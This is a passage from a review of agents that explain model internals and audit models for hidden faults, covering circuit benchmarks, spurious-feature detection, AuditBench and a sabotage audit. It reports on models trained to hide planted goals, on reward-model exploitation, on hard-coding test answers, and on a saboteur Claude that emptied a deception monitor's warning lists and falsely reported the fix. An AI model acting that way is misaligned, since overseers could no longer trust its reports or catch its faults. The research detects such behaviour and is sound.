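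The next step is to check whether each head is closer to its own group than to the others. If a is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b). A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 scores 0.67, while a head closer to another group than to its own scores below zero. The table gives the average over all heads and omits the greater-than circuit, for which Haklay and colleagues report no score.

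| Circuit | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent, average run | Agent, best run | One-shot, average run | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Recipient, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
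| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The experts' groups averaged 0.13 over the five circuits, the agent's −0.01 and the one-shot system's −0.03. The two systems scored about the same, and both did clearly better than chance. The agent's average run did not beat the experts on any circuit, but its best run did on three. Comparing its best run with the experts' groups favours the agent, because Haklay and colleagues chose that run by this same score, while the experts had only one set of groups. But a research team could legitimately choose a run the same way, since the test requires no answer key.

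The score is a limited measure of understanding. It depends only on the groups, not their descriptions, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and still give every group the wrong role. Heads that do different things can also score well as a group if they hardly affect the output, because exchanging them changes little. This might be why the experts' entity-tracking groups scored well even though many of the 40 value fetchers didn't behave as described. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

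### Circuits built to a known program

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits that implement known programs, to avoid doubtful labels and memorised answers. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 163 labelled components across 84 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

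Each network started as a short program that a compiler turned into a transformer. Compiled weights look unnatural, so an earlier benchmark used new networks trained to behave more like ordinary ones while keeping each step of the program in a known component. Khan and colleagues traced each component back to its line of the program and wrote down its role. They left out two versions of the Mary-and-John task because a model might have memorized the answer.

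One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x" at each position. For "c, x, a" it should output 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each letter as "x" or not, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, studies one component at a time. It plans and makes observations, proposes a hypothesis, and then designs an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times in total. When HyVE ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it found that the MLP's output for "x" was very different from its outputs for other letters, which were nearly identical to one another. It guessed that the MLP detects "x". It then replaced the output for an "x" with the output for a "c", and the model behaved almost exactly as if the letter had changed.

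### How the four models scored

For each component, HyVE chose one of five role tags and wrote a description. It also had to say what task the whole circuit performs. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each marked the descriptions as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the lower mark counted.

| Model running HyVE | Role tags correct | Description score | Overall task correct | Code that ran without error |
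|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. "Mapper", which means changing each input independently, is the correct tag for 72 of the 120 MLPs. "Aggregator", which means summarising several positions, is correct for 32 of the 43 attention heads. Someone who tagged every MLP "mapper" and every head "aggregator" would be right 64% of the time (104/163) without running an experiment. Claude scored 79%, which is clearly better than that, while Qwen's 67% is only slightly better.

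The task scores have a similar problem, since HyVE also receives five examples of the network's inputs and outputs. A model that reads "2, 4, 6 → 6, 12, 18" can work out that each number has been multiplied by the length of the list without looking inside the network. HyVE is even instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with its findings about the components. The experiments did help, since Gemini's task score fell from 83% to 73% without the initial observations and to 69% without validation. But the examples probably account for much of the remaining score.

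The description score is therefore the best remaining measure of whether the agent understood the parts. Human raters generally agreed with the LLM judges, and the score is strict because it takes the lower of two marks. Even so, 0.59 is modest for circuits that average two components and have at most ten.

### Why validation failed more often

Khan and colleagues read the agent's work on 17 components to see where it went wrong. One of them rated how well each hypothesis followed from the observations, from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all averaged 1.94, and Qwen averaged 1.41. Two people then rated whether the planned experiment would test the hypothesis. On that rating, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71.

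The averaging head in the "x" program shows how a weak test can miss an error. The head attends equally to every position so far and outputs the fraction of letters that are "x", but HyVE described it as attending more to the "x" positions. If one of three letters were an "x" and received half the attention, with a quarter going to each of the others, the head would output 1/2 instead of 1/3. HyVE planned to replace the head's output with its average value and see whether the fraction changed. This would test whether the head matters, but not where it attends. Looking at the attention pattern would have revealed the error in the description, which the raters marked as only partly right.

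Agents also need working code to carry out their plans. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without error, and it left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini did. HyVE allows five attempts at each stage. If each attempt had an independent 52% chance of working, at least one would succeed 97% of the time, so GPT-5.4 may well have repeated its mistakes. Common errors included giving arrays the wrong shape, misusing the supplied functions and forgetting the extra marker at the start of each sequence. Better tools could prevent many of these errors.

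Getting the agent to design a decisive experiment is harder, because it has to think of other explanations that would produce the same result. Left to itself, it may not test its explanation at all. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code on 31 of the circuits, using the same Claude model but without HyVE's fixed steps. It intervened on the network for only 15 of them. For 12 others it only observed the network, and for the remaining four it worked from the examples without loading the network. It still identified as many of the tasks as HyVE did, so someone who checked only the task description would not have noticed the missing tests.

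The evidence that validation is the main obstacle has some weaknesses. A hypothesis can follow perfectly from the observations and still be wrong, so the score of 1.94 doesn't mean the hypotheses were nearly always correct. The two people who rated the experiments agreed only moderately better than chance. Removing validation lowered Claude's description score only from 0.58 to 0.51 and Gemini's from 0.59 to 0.53. Most of the score came from the first hypothesis. Weak tests would explain why validation added so little, but HyVE's observations may also have lacked the information it needed.

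### Adding three numbers in Llama

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, which can answer prompts such as "12+30+7=". Earlier work had located a circuit for this task. Khan and colleagues chose ten components and determined the role of each with their own interventions, since the original study hadn't described them individually. One head carries the first number to the end of the prompt, another carries the second, and a third carries the last. The last number also has two backup heads. The other five components are MLPs and heads in late layers. Four of them seem to favour the answer under the logit lens, but removing them has little effect.

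Three people rated the descriptions, and the majority decided.

| Model running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's work on head 16.1, one of the backups, shows HyVE's loop working well. The head attended mostly to the third number, so Claude guessed that it was the main route for that number. Removing the head had no effect, which refuted the guess. Claude then suggested that the head was a backup and removed it together with the two stronger heads. Accuracy dropped much further than when only those two were removed. An agent that stopped at the attention pattern or the first experiment would have got this head wrong.

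Gemini often mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for one that produced it. For example, the model's last MLP had the strongest answer signal of any MLP under the logit lens, but removing it lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

Gemini came last here, although its descriptions had been the best on the benchmark by a tiny margin. This could be partly bad luck, since there were only ten components. But the benchmark's small circuits probably contain few backups and misleading signals of this kind, so they don't prepare an agent for an ordinary model or help a person choose an agent for one. Claude's score of 8 out of 10 is encouraging, though it covers a single circuit and was judged against a reference that Khan and colleagues wrote themselves.

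### Circuits made of features

Some researchers trace circuits through features instead of heads. This produces an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced which others on the way to one answer. A graph can contain hundreds of features, so someone has to sort them into groups that a person can follow. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one useful group would contain the features for Texas. Sorting a graph by hand takes one or two hours.

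Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) did this without an agent in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from its top exemplars and the words it promotes, and then sort the descriptions into groups. For 97 of 100 questions that required an intermediate step like Texas, the method found a group for that step. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, which is evidence that the model was using it.

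Patel and colleagues also compared the machine groups with human ones on 15 graphs. A language model wrote a description of each group, and a judge used it to pick out text that activated the group's features. The judge was right 82% of the time for both the human groups and machine groups of similar size. When the judge had to pick out the group's features from the features' own descriptions, it scored 81% on the machine groups and 67% on the human ones. That second test favors the machine method, which sorts features by those same descriptions. A person may group two features that respond to different text but play the same part in the calculation, and the test would score that group lower.

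Both tests measure whether a group is coherent, but a coherent group may not explain the answer. Patel and colleagues found that their labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show the structure found in earlier work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) suggests a stricter check, which compares the effect of swapping one group's features for another's with the effect of swapping random features, matched for number and layer. If the random swap changes the answer just as much, the group's label explains little. *ADAG* (2026) automates more of the work, from tracing the circuit to describing its groups of neurons.

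### The missing comparison with researchers

Haklay and colleagues' main test can't show whether their agent is better than a human expert, because it uses the experts' explanations as the answer key. The experts would score 100% by definition, and an agent that corrected one of their mistakes would lose marks. Khan and colleagues have an answer key that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but they never asked a researcher to explain the same circuits. It is therefore unclear whether a description score of 0.59 is well below what a trained person would achieve with the same tools and time.

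The swap test is the only measure in the two studies that could have favored either experts or agents, and the experts did better on it than the agent's average run on all five circuits. But the experts had carried out the original studies, so they had far more context than the agent. A fairer test could use Khan and colleagues' benchmark. Several researchers would explain a sample of its components using HyVE's tools within a time limit, and judges would score their descriptions without knowing who wrote them.

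## Auditing a whole model for faults

When an agent labels a neuron or explains a circuit, someone has already chosen the component and asked what it does. An auditor gets a whole model and has to find out whether anything is wrong with it, without knowing what to look for. The fault could be a preference for one group of people, a habit of flattering users or a rule that applies only when a certain company's name comes up. People use the audit to decide whether to retrain the model, restrict its use or release it, so a missed fault can leave a harmful model in use.

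In 2024, the agent MAIA made a dog classifier more accurate, though the experimenters told it what kind of fault to expect. Agents that had to discover the fault themselves have had mixed results. On a benchmark of 56 language models with planted faults, the best set-up succeeded in 58% of runs, and tools for looking inside the model added little beyond what agents could learn by talking to it. In one small test, a person working with an agent did much better than the agent alone. Nearly all of these scores come from faults that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than faults that arise in training.

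### Dogs and their backgrounds

A classifier has learned a spurious feature when it relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether MAIA could remove such features from ResNet-18, a small image classifier. Its training set, Spawrious, contains generated pictures of four dog breeds, each paired with one type of background. The test pictures change the pairings. If the bulldogs in training mostly stood on beaches, a classifier that associated beaches with bulldogs would do badly on a bulldog in the snow.

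The classifier's last layer has 512 neurons. The experimenters first narrowed these to 50 with a standard method, which predicts the breed from a weighted sum of activations and chooses the weights to minimise

prediction error + λ Σ|wᵢ|.

Here wᵢ is the weight on neuron i, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, leaving the neurons that help most. But if bulldogs and beaches nearly always occur together, a beach neuron helps about as much as a bulldog neuron, so the method can't reliably separate them.

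MAIA then experimented on each of the 50 neurons to find those that responded to a single breed regardless of the background. The pictures it started with, those that most strongly activated each neuron, came from the set with the misleading pairings, but it could also generate its own. It kept 22 neurons, and the experimenters trained a new classifier on those, still using the misleading pictures.

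| Neurons used | Number | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 512 | 0.731 |
| Standard selection | 50 | 0.779 |
| Random choice from those 50 | 22 | 0.705 |
| Standard selection | 22 | 0.757 |
| MAIA's choice | 22 | 0.837 |
| Standard selection, tuned on balanced pictures | 147 | 0.830 |
| Standard selection, using balanced pictures | 22 | 0.865 |

MAIA's choice of neurons cut the error rate from 26.9% to 16.3%. Using fewer neurons can't explain this, because the standard selection of 22 neurons did much worse. MAIA closed about three quarters of the gap between that selection and the best result. The best result required pictures balanced so that breed and background were no longer correlated, which can be hard to get because someone has to know about the fault before collecting them.

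The improvement is good evidence that MAIA's experiments were useful, because test accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of MAIA's labels. But it isn't evidence that MAIA can find an unknown fault, because the experimenters already knew that the classifier relied on backgrounds and asked MAIA which neurons didn't. The comparison also covers only one classifier and leaves out human researchers and one-shot labelling. A person could look through the exemplars of 50 neurons fairly quickly, although the dogs would mostly be in front of their usual backgrounds, which would make it hard to tell which of the two a neuron responds to.

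The same team also gave MAIA a task closer to a real audit. For a given ImageNet category, they asked MAIA to find settings in which ResNet-152 gave the correct label a low probability, or a subtype that the classifier clearly preferred. MAIA reported patterns for several categories, but for flagpoles it found that the classifier behaved much the same across its tests. Rott Shaham and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and say it revealed only broad types of failure. They published examples rather than a success rate, and there was no answer key to check them against. Errors by MAIA's image generator could also explain some of the low probabilities.

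### An agent that checks its own conclusion

A later agent, SAIA, had to find the fault itself. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. It is based on MAIA but runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested it on 130 object detectors with planted dependencies of 18 types. One bird detector gives a lower score if the bird isn't on a beach. Others favour red buses or aprons worn by women.

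Li and colleagues built the dependencies into these detectors rather than having the detectors learn them. They combined an ordinary object detector with a second model that checks for the planted condition. For example, if a picture contains a bird but no beach, the combined system lowers the bird detector's score by an amount that the experimenters set; otherwise it leaves the score unchanged.

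SAIA begins as MAIA would, by generating and editing pictures until it reaches a conclusion. It must then test that conclusion. A separate copy of Claude writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for pictures that should score low. All 20 pictures contain the object. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA receives the pictures and scores, looks for what it missed and starts another round. It can do this up to ten times but usually stops after two to four.

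In one case, SAIA concluded that a teddy-bear detector gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. The check showed that pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, with or without a classroom, so SAIA hypothesized instead that contact with children raised the scores.

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with a version of MAIA that had the same tools and language model but no self-check. They rated each description by how often it correctly predicted whether a new picture would get a high or low score. SAIA did better, and its descriptions improved over successive rounds. This measure favors SAIA because it closely resembles the self-check. But SAIA also beat a stronger competitor, which ran the MAIA-style agent ten times and kept the description that did best on the measure, so repeated attempts alone don't explain the gain.

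The gain looks smaller when descriptions are scored against the planted answer. GPT-4 read the true description of each detector and chose between SAIA's description and a competitor's. For strong dependencies, it chose SAIA's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Li and colleagues also built ten detectors with two planted dependencies each. Five gave a full score only if both conditions held, for example, if the bench was both wooden and on a beach. For the other five, either condition was enough.

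| Rule | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions needed | No self-check | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Both conditions needed | Self-check | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Either condition enough | No self-check | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Either condition enough | Self-check | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The self-check can easily catch a missing condition when both are necessary. If SAIA concludes only that the detector prefers wooden benches, many of the wooden benches in its test pictures will score low because they aren't on a beach. But when either condition is enough, every wooden bench scores high and the incomplete answer passes the check. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one condition. That can explain only one of its four failures, because in the other three it found neither. For the bench detector, it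 settled on "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which is close to both conditions but states neither correctly.

SAIA also did worse on dependencies that contradict stereotypes, such as an apron detector that prefers men. Li and colleagues think the language model's biases limit the hypotheses it generates. The image generator is similarly biased and almost always draws a man when SAIA prompts it for "a person wearing a tie". An auditor that shares its tools' biases may have trouble noticing an unusual fault. SAIA still improved on these detectors with more rounds.

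### Dependencies in ordinary vision models

Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and YOLOv8, whose dependencies came from training. SAIA reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms and that a version of YOLOv8 trained for driving relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

In a check on real photographs, YOLOv8's average score was 0.49 for pedestrians at crosswalks and 0.07 for pedestrians elsewhere, a larger gap than on generated pictures. The dependency SAIA had found for wine glasses in CLIP almost disappeared, with scores of 0.21 and 0.20. The photographs could differ in other ways, though. For example, pedestrians away from crosswalks might be further from the camera. Removing the crosswalk from the same photographs would be a better test.

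Even so, the YOLOv8 result would be worth following up for anyone planning to put the model in a car. It also shows that an agent can find a possible fault that nobody planted, though not how many others SAIA missed.

### Anthropic's auditing agents

Auditing a language model is harder in one respect, because the model may have learned to hide the fault. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three auditing agents. One investigates a model freely, using conversation, searches of the training data and interpretability tools. Another writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and 88% of its runs produced a test that could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The third holds hundreds of conversations at once to look for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review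 the many conversations it flagged.

Anthropic gave the investigator agent a challenge it had already set for human teams. The agent had to examine a language model trained to exploit errors in the systems that rate a model's answers during training, and to keep this goal secret. It found the goal in 13% of its runs. The agent tended to fixate on an early idea, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

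*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams had succeeded. The humans seem to have done better than the agent, but four teams are too few to say by how much. Their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%. Anthropic had also developed the agent on this challenge, so the agent's score may be too high.

Running many copies raised the success rate from 13% to 42%, but if the runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one success 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). Either the copies tended to make the same mistake, or the agent that combined their findings sometimes discarded the right answer.

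Anthropic describes interpretability tools and searches of the training data as "key" to winning the auditing game. An outside auditor would often be unable to use either, because both require access that developers rarely give.

### AuditBench's 56 models

Testing tools on one target can't show which ones work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, therefore built a larger benchmark from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

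Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good answers alone or good answers together with confessions to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions produced 56 models. The training against confession worked well. They report that the models trained on documents confessed 51% of the time before it and about 2% after the stronger version.

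The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. After a limited investigation, it listed ten possible faults, and a run counted as a success if an LLM judge found the planted fault on the list. This rule is generous because an agent that listed ten common faults, such as flattery, would sometimes succeed by luck. The agent could always talk to the model normally and usually had one other tool. Each set-up had 16 runs per model.

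| Tool added to conversation | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Bulk text completion | Has the model continue text outside a conversation | 58.0% |
| Bulk user sampling | Has the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Bulk prefilling | Chooses the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri conversations | Adds 50 conversations that another auditing agent, Petri, held with the model | 30.9% |
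| Honesty steering | Shifts the model's activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three bulk tools use a helper model to write up to 100 prompts at a time. When the auditing agent had to write the prompts itself, the same methods scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than conversation alone. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

### Looking inside against asking questions

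The benchmark tested five interpretability tools, with mixed results: SAE features, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On models trained on documents with the weaker protection against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on conversations with the same protection. With the stronger protection, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on models trained on documents and 3.8 on models trained on conversations.

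These effects nearly cancel out, so on average the five tools did no better than conversation. Much of this is because honesty steering lowered the average. The published figures imply that the other four tools averaged between 38% and 39%, a few points above conversation and far below the bulk tools.

Tools that read a model's internals can help in individual cases. When the agent audited a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, it found this fault in only one of 16 runs through conversation. It succeeded in eight runs when given a list of active SAE features, several of which concerned regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with either bulk text completion or bulk prefilling, neither of which uses the model's internals.

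In other cases the tool supplied good evidence but the agent didn't understand it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that gives the expected answers only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, yet the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". They also found that extra evidence could distract the agent. In runs where the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as in runs without them, and in many it followed up the summaries' ideas about self-preservation instead of looking for something new.

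These results are weaker evidence about interpretability research than they may seem. For SAE features, the logit lens and activation oracles, the agent received a fixed report on 50 general prompts and could not run the tools on its own prompts. It could question the model further, but it couldn't check whether a regulation feature became active when the conversation turned to a particular law. The SAE also came from the original Llama, so it may have lacked features for what later training added. An agent might do better if it could run its own experiments on the model's internals, or if it were based on a stronger model than Haiku.

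The difference from Anthropic's 2025 result is probably also due to which model was audited. Anthropic's model had learned about the rating errors partly from invented documents, and on AuditBench, interpretability tools helped most with models trained on documents. A developer who tested tools only on such models would overestimate the tools.

### A person and an agent together

AuditBench has no human auditors, but *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a person working with an agent. The team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless versions for comparison. Petri held about 2,100 conversations with each model. A researcher who does this work in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs.

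He got all five right. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic at over 97% for each saboteur and under 50% for each harmless model. In one conversation available to him, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI models for deception. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was fixed.

Petri's report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged nearly all the bad conversations individually, but its summary left them out and they barely changed the averages. If 20 of 2,100 conversations scored nine out of ten for sabotage instead of two, the average would rise by less than 0.07. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

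A better summary might reduce the need for a person here. Treutlein and colleagues also say that Petri would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones, because the saboteurs' averages would then have stood out. The test doesn't show how well the researcher would have done without Petri. Most importantly, the saboteurs had no training in hiding from an audit, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic.

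### Why planted faults may be a poor guide

Planting a fault tends to leave traces that an auditor can find without understanding the fault. On models trained on documents, bulk text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker protection and 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall score of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. This is probably because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour will produce similar documents when asked to continue a text. A model whose fault arose by accident has not been trained on such documents.

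Bulk user sampling benefits from a similar leak. The model that praises Anthropic's researchers had trained on conversations with them, so when it had to write the user's message, it often invented a user from Anthropic, and so the agent knew exactly what to test. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that this kind of narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A fault that develops gradually throughout training may be spread more widely.

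Planted faults also have to be easy to describe, or nobody could score the agent's answer. A real model might treat some requests badly for several overlapping reasons that no single sentence covers. SAIA had trouble with detectors that either of two conditions could trigger, which suggests that agents can fail on faults that are even slightly more complicated.

Faults from ordinary training can also be hard to notice because they often improve a model's test results. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) studied classifiers that had learned spurious features from ImageNet. The paper's correction made one classifier better at telling real pictures of a category from pictures that contained only the spurious feature, raising its score from 0.630 to 0.763, where 0.5 is chance. But accuracy on the standard test fell by 0.6%. Some of the new errors were on pictures labelled "puck" or "balance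 beam" in which the object was often out of view, so the classifier had been relying on spurious features to label them correctly.

Every model in AuditBench also has a planted fault, and the agent isn't penalized for false alarms, so a run can count as successful even if it contains nine wrong guesses. Some of those guesses may describe real quirks of Llama that nobody planted, but a developer would have to investigate them all. The agent itself wasted time on false leads when it used honesty steering, which often made models admit to faults they didn't have.

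These tests could also understate how well agents would find real faults, many of which may be less well hidden. On AuditBench's hardest models, trained on conversations with the stronger protection, the average success rate across all the tools was only 22.2%. Anthropic's agent for broad searches noticed an unplanned behaviour in Claude 4, a tendency to drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their training methods best imitates future models, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model. However, none of their models learned to recognise an audit and behave well until it was over. Treutlein and colleagues say their own test also leaves out this case.

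Discoveries in real models, such as YOLOv8's crosswalks, show what an agent can find but not what fraction of faults it misses. Two auditors working separately could provide a rough estimate. If one found ten faults and the other found eight, with four in common, the second would have found 40% of the first one's faults, which suggests about 20 in total (8/0.4). That total would be too low if both auditors tended to overlook the same faults, as two agents built on the same language model probably would.

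## Checking an agent's explanations

A wrong explanation can read as well as a right one, so anyone who receives thousands of explanations from an agent needs ways to test them. The table lists five checks in the order a reviewer would normally use them.

| Check | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict activations on new inputs | Some model calls per label | What the component does to the output; labels of the wrong breadth, if the inputs are badly chosen |
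| Intervene on the component | Access to the model's internals and an experiment for each claim | Components with backups; effects on prompts nobody tried |
| Compare with ground truth | Building or annotating components by hand | Mistakes that the agent makes only on ordinary networks |
| Rerun the code | Complete code and data, and often hours of a person's time | Working code that tests the wrong thing |
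| Ask people | Wages, usually for several raters per label | Anything the raters don't see or can't judge |

### Predicting activations on new inputs

A label is a prediction about when a component activates. If a neuron's label is "years between 2000 and 2003", the neuron should activate on "2001" and stay inactive on "pizza". A program can test this on thousands of inputs without supervision, so this test is the natural first check.

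Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* how much a loose version of this check can miss. They tested 300 labels from OpenAI's 2023 project, in which GPT-4 labelled neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. OpenAI had scored each label by the correlation between predicted and real activations. The 300 came from the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

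GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing examples of what each neuron's label described, and the experimenters measured whether the neuron activated on those examples. They also collected text that did activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered it. On average, a neuron activated on only 64% of the examples its label described, and the label covered only half of the text that activated the neuron. One neuron labeled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia.

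The labels did contain real information, since they scored zero when paired with random neurons. But OpenAI's score didn't show how often they were wrong, because it used only ten text excerpts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the score can catch the mistake only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of catching the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

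Among the 300 labels, OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1 with the stricter test's score. All 300 had OpenAI scores between 0.8 and 1, so there was little variation to correlate with the stricter score. Still, a reviewer would have gained nothing by relying on the highest-scoring labels in this group.

The remedy is to include inputs that could show a label is too broad, such as "2001" in this example, and inputs that could show it is too narrow. This works only if the label is clear enough to predict from. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's labels. One label, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could mean all Italian food or just the ingredients of pizza, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether it is correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language may be a better medium for explanations. FIND's numeric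 tasks avoid the problem by requiring the agent to submit code.

### Why scores need tests of their own

The formula that turns these predictions into a score can also be flawed. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that activates only on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Precision is the share of the pictures matching the label that also activate the neuron. Recall is the share of the pictures activating the neuron that also match the label. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pictures that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

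| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" full marks, and precision gives full marks to "dog" and "cat". Only IoU singles out the correct label.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two sanity checks. Both start from a correct label, recorded as a list of the inputs that contain the concept. The missing labels test deletes a random half of that list, as if the label were too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the list by adding random inputs, as if the label were too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score each time. They tried 18 measures on real neurons from vision and language models and on idealised neurons. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The five that passed were correlation,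 cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve).

Most failures happen because concepts are rare. If a neuron activates on ten of 10,000 images, and its label covers those ten and ten others, then half the images the label covers don't activate the neuron. The label is still right about 9,990 images, so its accuracy is 99.9%, but its F1 score is 0.67, compared with 1 for a perfect label. SAE features are designed to activate rarely, so this problem affects them more than it affects most neurons.

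This makes several scores from earlier sections look weaker. MAIA was compared with human researchers using an activation gap, which Oikarinen and colleagues class as a version of mean activation difference. That metric fails the missing labels test, so a label that is too narrow, like "huskies in snow" for a neuron that responds to all dogs, can still score well. Any test that generates new inputs from the label has the same weakness, including SAGE's generative accuracy. Delphi's detection score has the opposite problem if its non-activating sentences are random, because random sentences seldom reveal that a label is too broad.

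The choice of inputs can also make a good measure unreliable. Correlation passes both tests on a random sample of inputs but fails the extra labels test when half of the inputs are top exemplars, as in OpenAI's scoring. Oikarinen and colleagues also used each measure to rank correct and incorrect labels for neurons with known roles, such as the output neurons of a classifier. Ordinary correlation scored 0.88 out of 1, and correlation with OpenAI-style sampling scored 0.66. Oikarinen and colleagues present the two tests as a minimum, so a measure that passes both may still have other faults.

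### Test items that give away the answer

A high score means little if someone could get it without the label. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that this was possible in fuzzing, Delphi's test with marked tokens. In the fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 features, the most strongly activating token was exactly in the middle of the excerpt in 91% of the activating examples.

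One rule ignores the label and accepts an example whenever its middle token is marked. It was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over activating and non-activating examples, compared with 83.8% for the LLM judges, which had the labels. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. A rule that only counts the marks doesn't depend on the least certain part of that reconstruction, and it still scored 96.9%.

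The current version of Delphi has a similar flaw, because it always marks the same position in non-activating examples. It also tests each feature's label on 50 examples, ten of which come from the set it used to write the label.

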